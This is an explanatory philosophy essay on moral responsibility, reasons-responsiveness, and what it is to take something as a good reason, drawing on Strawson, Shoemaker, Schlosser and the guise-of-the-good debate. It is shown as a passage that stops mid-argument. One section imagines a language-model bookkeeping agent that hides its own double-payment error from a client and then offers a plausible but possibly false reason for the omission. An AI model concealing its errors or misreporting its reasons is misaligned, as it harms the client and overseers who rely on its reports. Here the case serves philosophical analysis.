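# Moral Responsibility and the Capacity to Judge One's Reasons, in People and Artificial Agents

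## What does it mean to be morally responsible for an action?

A person is morally responsible for an action when others can fairly praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging a person responsible involves attributing certain powers and capacities to them and seeing the action as the result, in the right way, of their using those powers. Most writers assume that normal adults have these powers and that very young children and non-human animals do not, but there is disagreement about what the powers are. Philosophers long treated this question as part of the debate about free will, and many have only recently made it a separate subject. They write far more about blame than about praise, partly because blame often exposes a person to a penalty, which makes it more pressing to know who can fairly be blamed.

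The same dispute now applies to artificial agents, computer systems that select actions to achieve goals. In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) imagine an investor who loses their savings. The investor would blame a human broker who chose the trades, but if a computer system chose them, the investor would be more likely to blame the programmer. Yet the programmers of a system that learns may not know what rules it follows. Whether people are right not to blame the system depends on what moral responsibility requires of any agent, human or artificial.

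The word "responsible" has other uses that are easy to confuse with moral responsibility. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect is causally responsible for it, but hardly to blame. When people say that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one, they mean that it has a duty to help, and they may say so before it has done anything. Legal liability also differs from moral responsibility. A court can make a blameless employer pay for damage that a careless employee did, and a man who forgets a promise to visit a friend in hospital may deserve reproach without having broken any law.

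### Praise, blame and the quality of will

Much of the present literature goes back to P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), in which he tried to reconcile two camps. One held that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The other held that determinism is no threat, because blame and punishment are useful ways of steering behaviour whether or not it is true. Strawson agreed with the second camp that determinism is no threat, but thought it had left out what people are actually doing when they blame one another.

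It had left out how much people mind about others' attitudes towards them. If someone accidentally treads on a man's hand while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but he will feel a resentment at the contempt that he does not feel at the accident. The difference lies in what Strawson called the quality of the other person's will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that an action shows. Sometimes, as with a deliberate insult, the disregard is the only injury.

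Resentment and gratitude are examples of what Strawson called reactive attitudes, the feelings with which people respond to the good or ill will of others. People also have similar feelings on behalf of others and about their own conduct. If someone crushes a man's hand out of ill will, a bystander feels indignation on the man's behalf, and the person who crushed it may feel guilt. Strawson thought all these attitudes reflect a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill, which people make of one another simply by dealing with one another.

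People swear at printers, and whole communities have blamed people who did nothing wrong. These reactions could not be mistaken if being responsible were only a matter of being their target, which is a worry for any account that starts from how people react. Many of Strawson's successors therefore ask when resentment is fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gideon Rosen's proposal that a person is blameworthy when the thoughts implicit in resenting them are true, one of these being that the person showed "an objectionable pattern of concern". On this kind of view, resenting a printer does not show that it is blameworthy, since a printer has no concern for anyone, good or bad.

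### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers also disagree about whether there is only one kind of blame. Susan Wolf had objected that theories which trace an action to the agent's own values capture only a superficial kind of responsibility. In 1996 Gary Watson replied that there are two kinds of responsibility and that neither is superficial. An action is attributable to a person when it expresses their values and so reflects on them, for example by showing that they are cruel or generous. A person is accountable for an action when others can fairly resent them or impose sanctions on them for it. Accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not, because it exposes the person to unwelcome treatment.

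*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) added the third term, answerability. A person is answerable for an action when others can fairly ask them to justify it by giving the reasons they saw for doing it.

A theft can show how the three senses of responsibility differ. Suppose an old woman gives a young neighbour her key so that he can water the plants, and he empties the cash tin in her kitchen. In the ordinary case, he is responsible in all three senses. The theft shows that he is callous, she can ask him why he did it, and she can resent him and demand the money back.

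The thief's accountability is in doubt if he grew up among people who despised trust and punished him for showing it, so that he found it overwhelmingly hard to learn any respect for a claim like hers. The theft is still attributable to him because it expresses his contempt for the trusting, and he is still answerable for it because he can give his reasons ("she left it lying there"). But Watson allowed that it may be unfair to hold such a person fully accountable, given the obstacles to his learning better.

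Suppose instead that the thief stole for a brother who has cheated him for years, whom he considers worthless and cannot stop loving. Shoemaker describes the mother of a serial killer similarly. Her devotion is part of who she is, but it rests on no judgement that she could defend, so she has no reasons to give if asked to justify it. If that is right, the thief's devotion reflects on him even though he cannot justify loving his brother, and so does the theft, so far as it comes from that devotion. In his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker ties each kind of responsibility to a different quality of will: attributability to character, answerability to judgement, and accountability to regard for others. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, an agent can have one of these qualities and lack another, so it can be responsible in one sense and not in another.

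Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She doubts that love is ever as independent of reasons as Shoemaker supposes. A woman who gave up her son at birth and never saw him again would presumably feel no such devotion, which suggests that the devotion responds to a shared history, which a mother can cite as a reason. Smith admits that examples will not settle this. Her stronger argument concerns words like "cowardly". People do not call a woman cowardly if she has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and cannot leave the house for fear of contamination, though the disorder explains much of what she does. Smith argues that they withhold the word because they do not think her answerable for the fear.

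Smith uses one of Shoemaker's own examples to argue against a separate category of accountability. Every year George gives his wife Martha carnations, which she dislikes, and every year he misses her hints. Martha is quietly disappointed, and Shoemaker counts George as only answerable. Suppose, Smith says, that one year Martha loses her temper and tells him so with open resentment. Neither George nor what he did has changed, so it would be odd if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility. This is an objection to any account that infers the kind of responsibility from the blamer's behaviour. It has less force against Watson, who is concerned with what treatment would be fair, which can depend on facts about the wrongdoer, such as the thief's childhood. Even if Smith is right that there is one underlying kind of responsibility, whether an action reflects on someone, whether they owe an explanation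 and whether they deserve a penalty remain separate questions.

### Control and knowledge

Most theorists agree on at least two conditions for moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* summarises. The agent must have the right sort of control over the action and must know certain things about it. Force or coercion takes away the required control, so a neighbour who takes an old woman's savings from a tin is not to blame if someone held a gun to his head. Ignorance also excuses him, at least when it is not his fault. For example, she may have told him that his wages were in the tin and forgotten that she kept her savings there too.

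Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller list four things the agent must be aware of: what they are doing, whether it is right or wrong, its likely consequences, and what else they could do. The agent need not be actively thinking about these things. A driver who gets home safely while thinking about something else has still been keeping track of pedestrians and traffic signs, and if the distraction causes an accident, nobody accepts it as a defence. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller suspect that the knowledge condition is part of the control condition, since nobody can control an action in any robust sense without some grasp of what it is.

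Among those who think responsibility is compatible with determinism, the most popular account of control is reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and adjust one's conduct to them across a range of situations. Its most influential version comes from Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*. They start from a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Jones is deciding whether to do something that Black wants him to do. Black will interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it, but Jones decides to do it on his own and Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the action, which they call the mechanism. If Black had left it alone, Jones's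 ordinary deliberation would have responded to a good reason for refusing, whereas hypnosis or an irresistible urge would not have.

To be responsive to reasons, the mechanism needs both receptivity, the capacity to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity, the capacity to turn that recognition into choice and then conduct. It is hard to say how much of each an agent needs. If responsibility required acting on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it. But it is too lax to require only that the agent would have acted on some reason or other. A shoplifter who would hold back only in one bizarre circumstance meets that condition, yet, as *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* points out, he does not seem responsible on that basis.

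Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to require more of receptivity than of reactivity. The reasons the agent would recognise must form an understandable pattern. Someone who sees that a fine of a hundred pounds is reason enough not to park on the pavement, but does not see that a fine of two hundred is too, has not grasped how reasons fit together. Some of the reasons must also be moral. Reactivity requires only that the mechanism would respond to some sufficient reason to do otherwise. Critics have focused on this unequal treatment.

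Research on addiction shows why it is worth distinguishing between recognising reasons and reacting to them. People with addictions do hold off when a police officer is standing next to them, and many will forgo a drug for a modest payment, so their desires are not literally irresistible. This counts against the view, common among philosophers, that addicts recognise excellent reasons to stop but cannot act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an alternative in which much of the trouble starts earlier, with distorted impressions of themselves and their prospects that they only sometimes manage to correct. That would be closer to a failure to recognise reasons than to a failure to react to them.

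People can respond to reasons without deliberating. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller mention the person who sees a child drowning and jumps in without a thought. The child's danger guided the rescuer's action, and few people would withhold praise because the rescuer did not stop to think.

### Excuses and exemptions

An agent can have a capacity without being able to use it at a given moment. A woman who reads French keeps that general capacity when she is asleep or in the dark, but she lacks the specific ability to read the page in front of her. In 2015, Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit drew this distinction for the capacity to respond to reasons. It helps explain why there are two kinds of plea against blame.

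Strawson divided the pleas people make against blame into excuses and exemptions. Excuses, such as "He didn't realise" or "he was pushed", concern a particular injury. They show that it was consistent with the regard people demand of each other, or that the agent had no real chance to do better. Others can still resent the agent for other actions. Exemptions, such as "He's only a child", apply when others can't reasonably demand such regard from someone, temporarily or permanently, because he lacks the general capacity for it. People tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude towards such a person. They treat, train or manage him, and they may fight him, but they cannot quarrel with him.

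The two distinctions do not match perfectly. Strawson grouped "he has been under very great strain" with the exemptions, although a person under strain may keep the general capacity and be temporarily unable to use it. But distinguishing between having a capacity and exercising it helps prevent a common mistake, which is to assume that if a theory requires responsible agents to have some capacity, it also requires them to exercise it every time they act. Someone who could have thought about what they were doing but did not bother is not exempt and usually has no excuse.

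### Determinism

Incompatibilists think that none of this is enough. They argue that if the remote past and the laws of nature determine what everyone does, then no action is really up to the person who performs it, because nobody controls the past or those laws. Compatibilists reply that people in a deterministic world would still deliberate, recognise reasons and act on them, and that responsibility requires no more freedom than this. Strawson added that nobody could give up the reactive attitudes entirely because of a theory. According to De Mesel's *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, Strawson later abandoned one of his arguments against the relevance of determinism and came to hold that responsibility does require the ability to do otherwise.

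The rest of this discussion assumes that compatibilism is true, as Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also do. If determinism rules out responsibility, it does so for people and machines alike, so it cannot distinguish them. Someone who believes that humans have a special, undetermined freedom will see a difference, but whether humans have it is hotly contested, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller know of nobody who has claimed it for an artificial system.

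Compatibilists have not agreed on how much recognising a reason involves. Suppose a woman sees a man struggling to get a pushchair up the station steps, and she takes the other end. His difficulty guided what she did. She may also have judged that it was a normative reason, one that really counted in favour of helping. She could then question that judgement and give it up if, for instance, she noticed that he was stealing the pushchair. An agent might conceivably be guided by a reason without being able to judge whether it is a normative one. The question is whether a responsible agent must be able to judge its reasons or need only be able to act on them.

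## What is the difference between taking something as a reason and taking it as a good reason?

Nora is an assistant who keeps the accounts of a small bakery. While writing the baker's monthly summary, she notices that she paid one of his suppliers twice, which has cost him £400. She leaves the mistake out of the summary because telling him would upset him.

That "because" could mean several things. She may have panicked at the thought of upsetting him, she may have calmly chosen to stay silent to avoid upsetting him, or she may have judged that this was a good reason to stay silent. We need to distinguish these cases before we can say whether responsible agents must be able to judge their reasons.

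### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

If the baker knows about the double payment, he can ask the supplier for his money back. This counts in favour of telling him, so Nora has a normative reason to tell him, whether or not she thinks of it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. Nora's motivating reason for staying silent is that the news would upset him. A merely explanatory reason helps to explain an action without being something the person acts on. For example, a client may once have shouted at Nora over a smaller mistake, and she may have avoided such conversations ever since without noticing it.

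The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses Othello to show how motivating, explanatory and normative reasons can differ. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. Since she has in fact been faithful, the explanatory reason is that he believes she has not. He has no normative reason to kill her, because she is innocent and infidelity would hardly justify killing her anyway.

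Often the consideration that motivates a person is also a good reason for the action. A chancellor may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, which favours the tax. But a corrupt chancellor could introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, so an observer cannot tell a person's motivating reason from the action alone, even when the action is right. Knowing what the person had in mind isn't enough either, because people often see two reasons for doing something and act on only one. Nora may realise that silence will also protect her job. If she stays silent to protect her job, the baker's feelings are not her motivating reason, even if she sincerely mentions them when asked.

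### From a cause to a judgement

The weakest role a consideration can play is to cause behaviour without being a reason for which the person acts. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, imagines someone with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm and runs for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and he runs because of it, but he is not acting for that reason. Silverstein attributes the flight to the phobia rather than to the person. Nora would be in much the same position if the thought of the baker's face made her slam the laptop shut and the firm's system then sent out the summary unchanged.

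Suppose instead that Nora stays calm, considers one version of the summary that mentions the mistake and one that doesn't, and sends the second because the first would upset him. If she learned that he laughs off this sort of thing, she would tell him, and if she could think of a gentle way to break the news, she might use it. She takes the prospect of upsetting him as a reason in the minimal sense, which means that she lets it guide her choice as a ground for that choice, without judging whether it is a good reason. A small child who hides a broken cup so that his mother won't be sad may be doing the same.

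Nora does more than the child if she also judges that the baker's distress really favours keeping quiet. Like anyone who acts on a consideration, she can be wrong about the facts, since the baker might not be upset at all. But because she also judges the consideration, she can be wrong about whether the facts favour keeping quiet. The baker may well be upset, and that may still be no reason to keep quiet.

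Finally, she can ask whether her judgement is right. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, thought that the whole problem of what people ought to do and believe arises from this ability. Human beings can attend to their own impulses and question them, asking, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" (quoted by Thomas Nagel in *Universality and the Reflective Self*).

Questioning a reason can change why someone acts, even when the action stays the same. In *Controlling our Reasons*, Keeling describes Julia, who volunteers for a charity to improve her CV. In one version, Julia learns that people in her intended career do not list volunteering on their CVs, so what she took to be a reason was not one. In another, she reads some ethics and decides that personal gain may be a reason to volunteer but is the wrong kind. She keeps volunteering in both versions, but for the skills she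 will gain in the first and for the people she will help in the second.

Nora could find fault with her reason in similar ways. She might decide that a grown man's distress at bad news is no reason at all to hide it from him, or that it is a reason but matters less than £400. Or she might decide that someone who looks after another person's money should not consider such things. She could reach any of these conclusions without learning anything new about the baker, which helps to show the difference. An agent that is merely guided by a consideration adjusts when the facts seem to change, while one that judges the consideration can also adjust by rethinking what the same facts count for.

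If Nora judges her reason, she presumably has a further reason for that judgement, which she could judge in turn, so there may seem to be a regress. Keeling replies that people only need to be able to question their reasons, not to have questioned everything behind them, and that many chains of reasons will end in some principle about what counts as a reason. Keeling compares this with answering a small child who keeps asking "why?", where the adult may run out of patience but does not get confused.

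Someone therefore takes something as a good reason, in the demanding sense, when they judge that it really favours the action and could question and revise that judgement. The evaluative capacity is the ability to make and revise such judgements. Nora still has it when she is in a hurry and acts on the first consideration she thinks of, but the child with the broken cup may not have it yet.

### Schlosser's account

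Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* gives the most detailed account of what it is to take something as a reason. He reaches it by considering two models that he thinks go wrong in opposite directions.

According to the desire-belief model, which goes back to Donald Davidson (1963), people act for reasons when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause the action in the right way. Nora keeps quiet because she wants the baker to stay happy and believes that her silence will keep him happy. The model explains how reasons can move people, and it doesn't require conscious deliberation. Schlosser's main objection is that a desire can move someone who sees nothing good in what they desire. The model also doesn't fit deliberation well, because the option that someone ranks highest may not be the one they want most. Davidson later argued that to desire something is to see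 it as desirable, but Schlosser finds this hard to believe because people have desires that conflict with their values.

A further objection is that people rarely think about their own desires when deciding what to do. Mona, who is considering a weekend in Paris, thinks about the exhibition at the Louvre and hardly considers her wish to see it. Schlosser admits that the model can allow for this if desires stay in the background and explain why certain considerations appeal to someone.

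The deliberative model identifies people's reasons with the things they weigh in conscious deliberation. This allows for judgements about what is worthwhile, but requiring deliberation is too strict. If Pete takes an umbrella because of the clouds, he acts for a reason even if he picks it up out of habit, without deliberating. Schlosser knows of nobody who holds the model in its pure form. He keeps the idea that people's reasons are the things they take to justify what they do, but drops the requirement of conscious deliberation.

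He then separates four ways of explaining an action by reasons, each of which adds something to the one before.

| Type of explanation | What explains the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Psychological | Mental states, conscious or not | An old memory of an angry client makes Nora avoid the subject |
| B. Psychological reason | Mental states that also make the action rational | Nora wants the baker to be happy and believes that silence will keep him happy |
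| C. The agent's reasons | The agent takes something as a reason | Nora takes the baker's distress to justify her silence |
| D. Good reasons | The agent takes something as a reason, and it is a good one | Nora waits until tomorrow because the baker is at his father's funeral |

Defenders of the desire-belief model will say that B and C do not differ, because a person's reasons are just their desired ends and their beliefs about how to achieve them. Schlosser answers with the willing addict, a character from Harry Frankfurt's theory of the will. The willing addict is content with his desire for the drug. He takes it only because he wants it, knowing that he has no good reason to. His desire and his belief about how to satisfy it explain the action and make it rational in a thin sense, yet he doesn't think anything justifies it. The example will not persuade someone who thinks the addict must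 at least see something good in the pleasure. This disagreement is part of a wider dispute about whether people can act for a reason without seeing any good in it.

Schlosser's other main character, George, finds racist thoughts coming into his head when he is deciding what to do, and dismisses them because they conflict with his values. His case is a problem for Mark Schroeder's proposal that to take a consideration as a reason is to find it salient, so that one keeps thinking of it when thinking about the action. George's racist thoughts are salient, but he does not take them as reasons.

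Schroeder's proposal is a dispositional account, which explains reason-taking by tendencies to think and act in certain ways. Content accounts instead explain it by a belief, or something like one, that the consideration is a reason. Schlosser thinks most versions are too strong. People seldom have such a belief consciously in mind, since "we usually reason with reasons, not about them". T. M. Scanlon requires only that the person has formed the belief on reflection at some point, but even this excludes too many cases. In an unfamiliar situation, something may strike a person as an obviously good reason though they have never reflected on it. Other reasons are so much a part of someone's upbringing that they never think to examine them.

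A weaker version of the content account would require only that the person is disposed to agree that the consideration is a reason. George's case is a problem for this version. Suppose that his childhood has left him disposed to agree with racist claims, including claims about what is a reason for what, and that he has never endorsed them on reflection. He may still never act in light of them. According to Schlosser, it would be hard to deny that George took the racist considerations as reasons if he were disposed to bring them up himself to justify a racist action.

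Schlosser builds his own account around this disposition. Applied to Nora, it holds that she takes the baker's distress as a reason for silence in her practical reasoning if and only if:

1. she takes it to be the case that telling him would upset him;
2. taking this to be the case disposes her to keep quiet;
3. she is aware that it disposes her to keep quiet;
4. she is disposed to give it as a reason for keeping quiet when she explains, justifies or discusses what she does;
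5. the disposition to give it as a reason causes, in the right way, the disposition to keep quiet.

Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Nora meets the first if it seems to her that he would be upset. The awareness in the third may be only that the thought of his distress draws her attention towards silence. The discussion in the fourth can be one she has with herself. The fifth condition matters more, because it connects the reason she would give with what moves her. Someone may be disposed to mention a reason only because it is respectable, and never be moved by it.

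For habits, Schlosser drops the requirement that anything occur to the person at the time. For example, Pete locks his front door every morning without thinking about why. He still does it for a reason, as long as his disposition to cite, say, the risk of burglary helps to explain the habit.

The fourth condition is the most important, and it is less secure than it looks. Schlosser says that people start to see and give things as reasons through upbringing and imitation. A trainee might pick up the phrase "I didn't want to upset them" from her colleagues and repeat it whenever anyone asks her to justify herself. She might even come to act on it because she has learned to say it, yet have no idea what would make it a good or bad answer. She would seem to meet all five conditions, but it is doubtful that she takes anything to be justified.

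Schlosser has a partial answer. Someone who has to defend an action may realise that her reason was no good and stop being disposed to offer it. He also thinks it plausible that a rational agent's reason-taking must respond, at least to some extent, to her considered judgements. The trainee who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one lacks this responsiveness. With this requirement, Schlosser's account comes close to the demanding sense, even for people who have never examined the reason in question.

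He accepts that his account excludes non-human animals and three-year-olds. They can still act for reasons in weaker ways, and even for good reasons, in the sense that they choose good means to their ends. But they cannot take themselves to be justified in choosing those means or pursuing those ends.

### Other uses of the same words

Schlosser's "taking as a reason" already means taking as a justification, so it is stronger than the minimal sense. Other authors use nearly the same words for different things. Silverstein discusses an example from Kieran Setiya in which a man runs out of his burning house and leaves his family inside. When challenged, the man agrees that the danger does not justify his running away but says that it is still his reason for doing it. He takes the danger as his reason in Setiya's sense but not in Schlosser's. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason*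 (1996), Michael Bratman writes about treating a desire as reason-giving, which can involve deciding to let that desire count in one's reasoning and planning. For Schlosser, people usually take facts about the world as reasons, and they seldom decide to do so.

Philosophers also disagree about what "taking" means. Some think that to take something to be a reason is to believe that it is one. Others think that it need only seem to be one, in the way that a stick in water seems bent. Hlobil (2021), in *The Guise of Good Reason*, notes that something can still seem true to a person who believes it is false. It still seems to him that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, although he believes that there are not. A seeming of this sort is not enough for the demanding sense. Silence may still seem right to Nora after she has concluded that the baker's distress is no reason for it, but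 her judgment is what she concluded, not how things seem to her.

These differences in usage can make a disagreement look deeper than it is, or hide one. A philosopher who says that every responsible agent takes things as reasons may mean only that considerations guide the agent's choices, which might also be true of a clever animal. Another may mean by the same sentence that every responsible agent can justify itself.

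### Three readings of "good reason"

A reason can be good in the sense that it really favours the action, even if other reasons outweigh it. The fact that a joke is funny is still a reason to tell it when the joke would embarrass somebody in the room. The demanding sense uses this meaning of "good".

On a second, stricter reading, which Hlobil adopts, a good reason is sufficient and undefeated, so it is enough to support the action in the circumstances. He argues that people who act on practical reasoning always take their reasons to be good in this way. Suppose Nora thinks that the baker's distress counts for something but that she ought to tell him anyway, and then keeps quiet. The two readings differ on whether she takes her reason as a good one. She does in the demanding sense, because she has judged that it really favours silence, even though she has also judged that it is not strong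 enough to settle the matter. If the demanding sense required her to think it strong enough, then people who knowingly do what they think they should not would fail to meet it, although they are often the people others most readily blame.

On a third reading, a good reason is a morally good one. Hlobil points out that Satan can think his reasons support what he does without thinking they are morally good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man runs into a burning house because he can help a trapped child escape, but he cares only about the reward he expects. He acts on a fact that is a moral reason, and he may judge it an excellent reason, but he does not respond to it as a moral one. So the capacity to evaluate reasons does not by itself include an understanding of morality. A fraudster could be very good at questioning and revising his reasons while considering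 only his own interests.

### Judging a reason without thinking about reasons

Taking something as a good reason, in the demanding sense, does not require people to stop before each action and say to themselves, "This is a good reason." The judgement can be quick and unspoken. Hlobil imagines a bodyguard who decides within a split second on a complicated manoeuvre to protect her client. He counts this as practical reasoning because she decides on the basis of particular considerations, whether or not she consciously deliberates. The example does not prove that she judged those considerations to be good reasons, but it shows that a quick, unspoken decision does not rule this out. Better evidence would be how she responds when something counts against her reason. She will stop if she sees that the "gun" is an umbrella, but that only requires her to change her mind about the facts. If a colleague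 later persuades her that a threat to a client's belongings is no reason to knock a bystander over, and she acts differently next time, she has revised a judgement about what counts as a good reason.

A person also does not need the word "reason" to judge whether a reason is good. People assess reasons with phrases like "so what?", "fair enough" and "that's no excuse". A ten-year-old who hits his sister and says "she started it" may come to see that this doesn't make hitting her all right, even though he has never used the expression "counts in favour of".

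Some philosophers go further and hold that people can respond to the force of a reason without any such concept. Someone can think about Superman without thinking of him as Superman, by thinking about Clark Kent. In the same way, David Velleman suggests in a proposal Silverstein discusses, someone might respond to the force of a reason by noticing how it would help to make sense of the action, without thinking of it as a justification. Silverstein replies that this works only if the force of a reason is identical to its helping to make sense of the action, as Superman is identical to Clark Kent. He is sympathetic to the idea that the force of a reason is identical to some property of this kind, but the idea is controversial. The demanding sense does not depend on it. Nora needs some way of thinking that a consideration does or does not count in favour of what she is doing, however she puts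 it.

### The same mistake made by a software agent

Suppose a software agent built on a language model keeps the baker's accounts. It pays the supplier twice and leaves the mistake out of the monthly summary because telling the baker would upset him. The word "because" is as unclear here as it was in Nora's case.

The agent might have a separate filter that scores each sentence of a draft for how likely it is to upset the reader and deletes the highest-scoring ones. The prospect of upsetting the baker would then cause the omission, much as Nora's panic did, but the agent would not have chosen silence for that reason.

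The baker's distress would guide the agent's choice only if the agent compared a summary that mentions the mistake with one that omits it, and chose the second because it predicted that the first would upset him. Its choice would then depend on that prediction. If the baker's emails showed that he likes to hear about problems at once, the agent would report the double payment. If it could spare him in some other way, such as by getting the refund first, it might do that instead. This is the pattern that the minimal sense describes, although whether a computer system could take anything as a reason at all is a separate question.

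To take his distress as a good reason, the agent would also need an assessment of what the distress counts for, separate from its prediction of it. It could then stop treating the distress as a point in favour of silence while still predicting it with the same confidence. It would have to be able to make that change by questioning the assessment, for instance by considering that the money is the baker's and that people want to know about their losses even when the news upsets them. If it had revised its judgement about what counts, its handling of other clients and other kinds of bad news should change too.

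Neither the change in behaviour nor the agent's own explanation would be conclusive. An operator could produce the same change by adding an instruction to ignore clients' feelings, and an agent that merely followed the instruction would not have judged anything. If the baker asked why it had kept quiet, a language model could easily answer "I didn't want to upset you", whatever had led to the omission. The agent might then not meet Schlosser's conditions, because its disposition to give the baker's distress as its reason might have had nothing to do with the silence. If the filter had deleted the missing sentence, the agent would be justifying a choice that it never made.

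## Can anyone act for a reason without thinking it a good one?

Suppose Nora decides that the baker's distress is no reason at all to hide the double payment from him, and then hides it anyway because telling him would upset him. A view that goes back at least to Plato holds that this cannot happen, because anyone who acts intentionally sees something good in the action, or some reason for it. This view is called the guise of the good, after a phrase used by Thomas Aquinas.

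If the view is right, nobody can take something as a reason in the minimal sense without also thinking it a good one. Every agent would then have much of the evaluative capacity, though perhaps not the ability to question its judgements. It would therefore matter much less whether responsibility requires that capacity.

Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, derives the thesis from two main claims. The first is that people who act intentionally act for what they take to be reasons, and the second is that a fact is a reason for an action only because it shows that the action has some value. He concludes that people who act intentionally do so because they believe there is some good in what they are doing.

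The thesis requires only that the person believe there is some good in the action, and that good may be selfish, outweighed or imaginary. Raz thinks the thesis fits Hitler more easily than the local grocer. The belief also doesn't have to be in the person's mind at the time. Raz gives the example of his belief that his mother was thirty when he was born, which he had probably not thought of for twenty years. He also counts acting on principle as a good, so the thesis covers a miner who votes against closing his pit with no hope of saving it.

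As Kirwin notes in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (2023), most recent authors ask, like Raz, whether the agent sees any good in the action. Other versions of the guise of the good thesis concern desires or intentions, or require only that the action seem good. Hlobil cites a template by Eugene Chislenko that generates 243 versions.

### Making sense of what one does

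The best-known argument for the thesis comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She thought that when people act intentionally, one can ask them why and expect a reason. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, illustrates where such questions stop. If a man pumping water says he wants it to flow a mile further south, one can still ask why. If he says it will reach children who have no other clean water, there is nothing left to ask, because he has said what is good about it. Anscombe contrasts this with someone who finds all the green books in his house and spreads them on the roof "for no particular reason". Onlookers can see what he is doing but can't make sense of it.

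An action can also fail to make sense to the person who performs it. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, retells the story of Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming and knelt in front of it. "It seemed to make perfect sense to me," he said later, but when the driver demanded an explanation, he had none. Boswell uses the case to support the principle that nobody acts for a reason, in the full sense, unless the action is intelligible to them. Defenders of the guise of the good say they can explain this principle, because an action makes sense to people when they see good in it.

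The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that seeing an action as good does not make it intelligible. Dave's case supports his objection, since kneeling struck Dave as what he should do and he still saw no point in it. Boswell replies that the agent must see some specific good in the action. This reply saves the explanation, but it also suggests that what Dave lacked was an aim. Nora aims to spare the baker distress, and she and everyone else can understand that aim whether or not she thinks it justifies her silence.

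Donald Davidson approached the thesis through desire. He held that when people act for a reason there is, from their point of view, "something to be said for the action". Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve its taste. His desire supports adding sage only if it supplies a premise in favour of doing so, and "I improve the taste" is not such a premise. Davidson therefore expressed the desire as the value judgement that improving the taste is desirable.

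Raz argues instead from Anscombe's observation that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. A man who slips on ice may know that he is falling, but his knowledge does not make him fall. When he walks to the shop, his beliefs about the walk lead him to set out and guide him until he arrives. Raz infers that the man approves of the walk in the light of those beliefs, and so sees some value in it. Critics doubt this inference, since beliefs about an action might guide someone through it without amounting to approval.

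### Wanting what is bad

Michael Stocker complained in 1979 that philosophers seemed to assume that "the good and only the good attracts". People who feel disgust or shame at themselves sometimes set out to harm themselves, and someone who has had a terrible day may decide to ruin the little they achieved. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) wanted a theory that allowed for agents who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". His main example is the Satan of *Paradise Lost*, who says, "Evil be thou my Good." Velleman says Satan would be "just another well-intentioned fool" if he came to believe that evil really was good.

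Anscombe had already suggested that the good Satan sees in evil might be his liberty in refusing to submit. Gregory (2013), in *The Guise of Reasons*, objects that this makes Satan too tame, because decent people value liberty too, and he would differ from them only in how much weight he gave it. On the other side, Tenenbaum points out that Satan shows no taste for foul food or badly played music, as he presumably would if badness itself attracted him. Examples like these are unlikely to settle the dispute, but Velleman also has a more general argument.

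Velleman objects to Davidson's move from wanting something to judging it desirable. A young child, he argues, wants things long before she has the idea of something being worth wanting. Adults have to teach her that idea, and they do it by disciplining desires she already has.

A defender might answer that the child needs no such idea. To believe something is to regard it as true, without a separate thought about truth, and perhaps to want something is to regard it as good in the same way. Velleman replies that someone who imagines that it is snowing also regards this as true, in imagination, but has made no judgement about the weather. Belief counts as a judgement because people regulate it by evidence in order to believe what is true, and he finds no sign that they regulate desire in order to want what is good. They do seem to regulate desire by whether a thing is attainable, since they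 can wish for the impossible but cannot desire it. If so, a desire justifies an action no more than a fantasy does.

Gregory thinks desire is more like belief than this. Nobody can come to believe that grass is blue, or to want a saucer of mud, because someone offers them money (though they might want to eat the mud for the money). This suggests that people desire only what they see some reason for. People plausibly have reason to do only what they can do, and if so, Gregory's view would explain why they can't desire the impossible. The limit Velleman noticed therefore fits both views.

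Velleman's argument leaves open whether people must judge their reasons later, when they decide what to do. Raz, for one, makes no claim about desire.

### Setiya's argument

In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Setiya argues that acting for a reason involves a belief about what explains the action and requires none about what justifies it. He gives examples of people who knowingly pursue what they consider worthless, but he realises that these will not persuade everyone. His main argument, which Silverstein (2010) reconstructs in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, goes roughly as follows, with Nora as the agent:

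1. Whenever people act intentionally, there is something they are doing intentionally in the belief that they are doing it.
2. This is a necessary truth, so a theory of acting for reasons has to explain it.
3. The guise of the good does not explain it. Nora could think that the baker's distress favours silence without believing that she is keeping silent.
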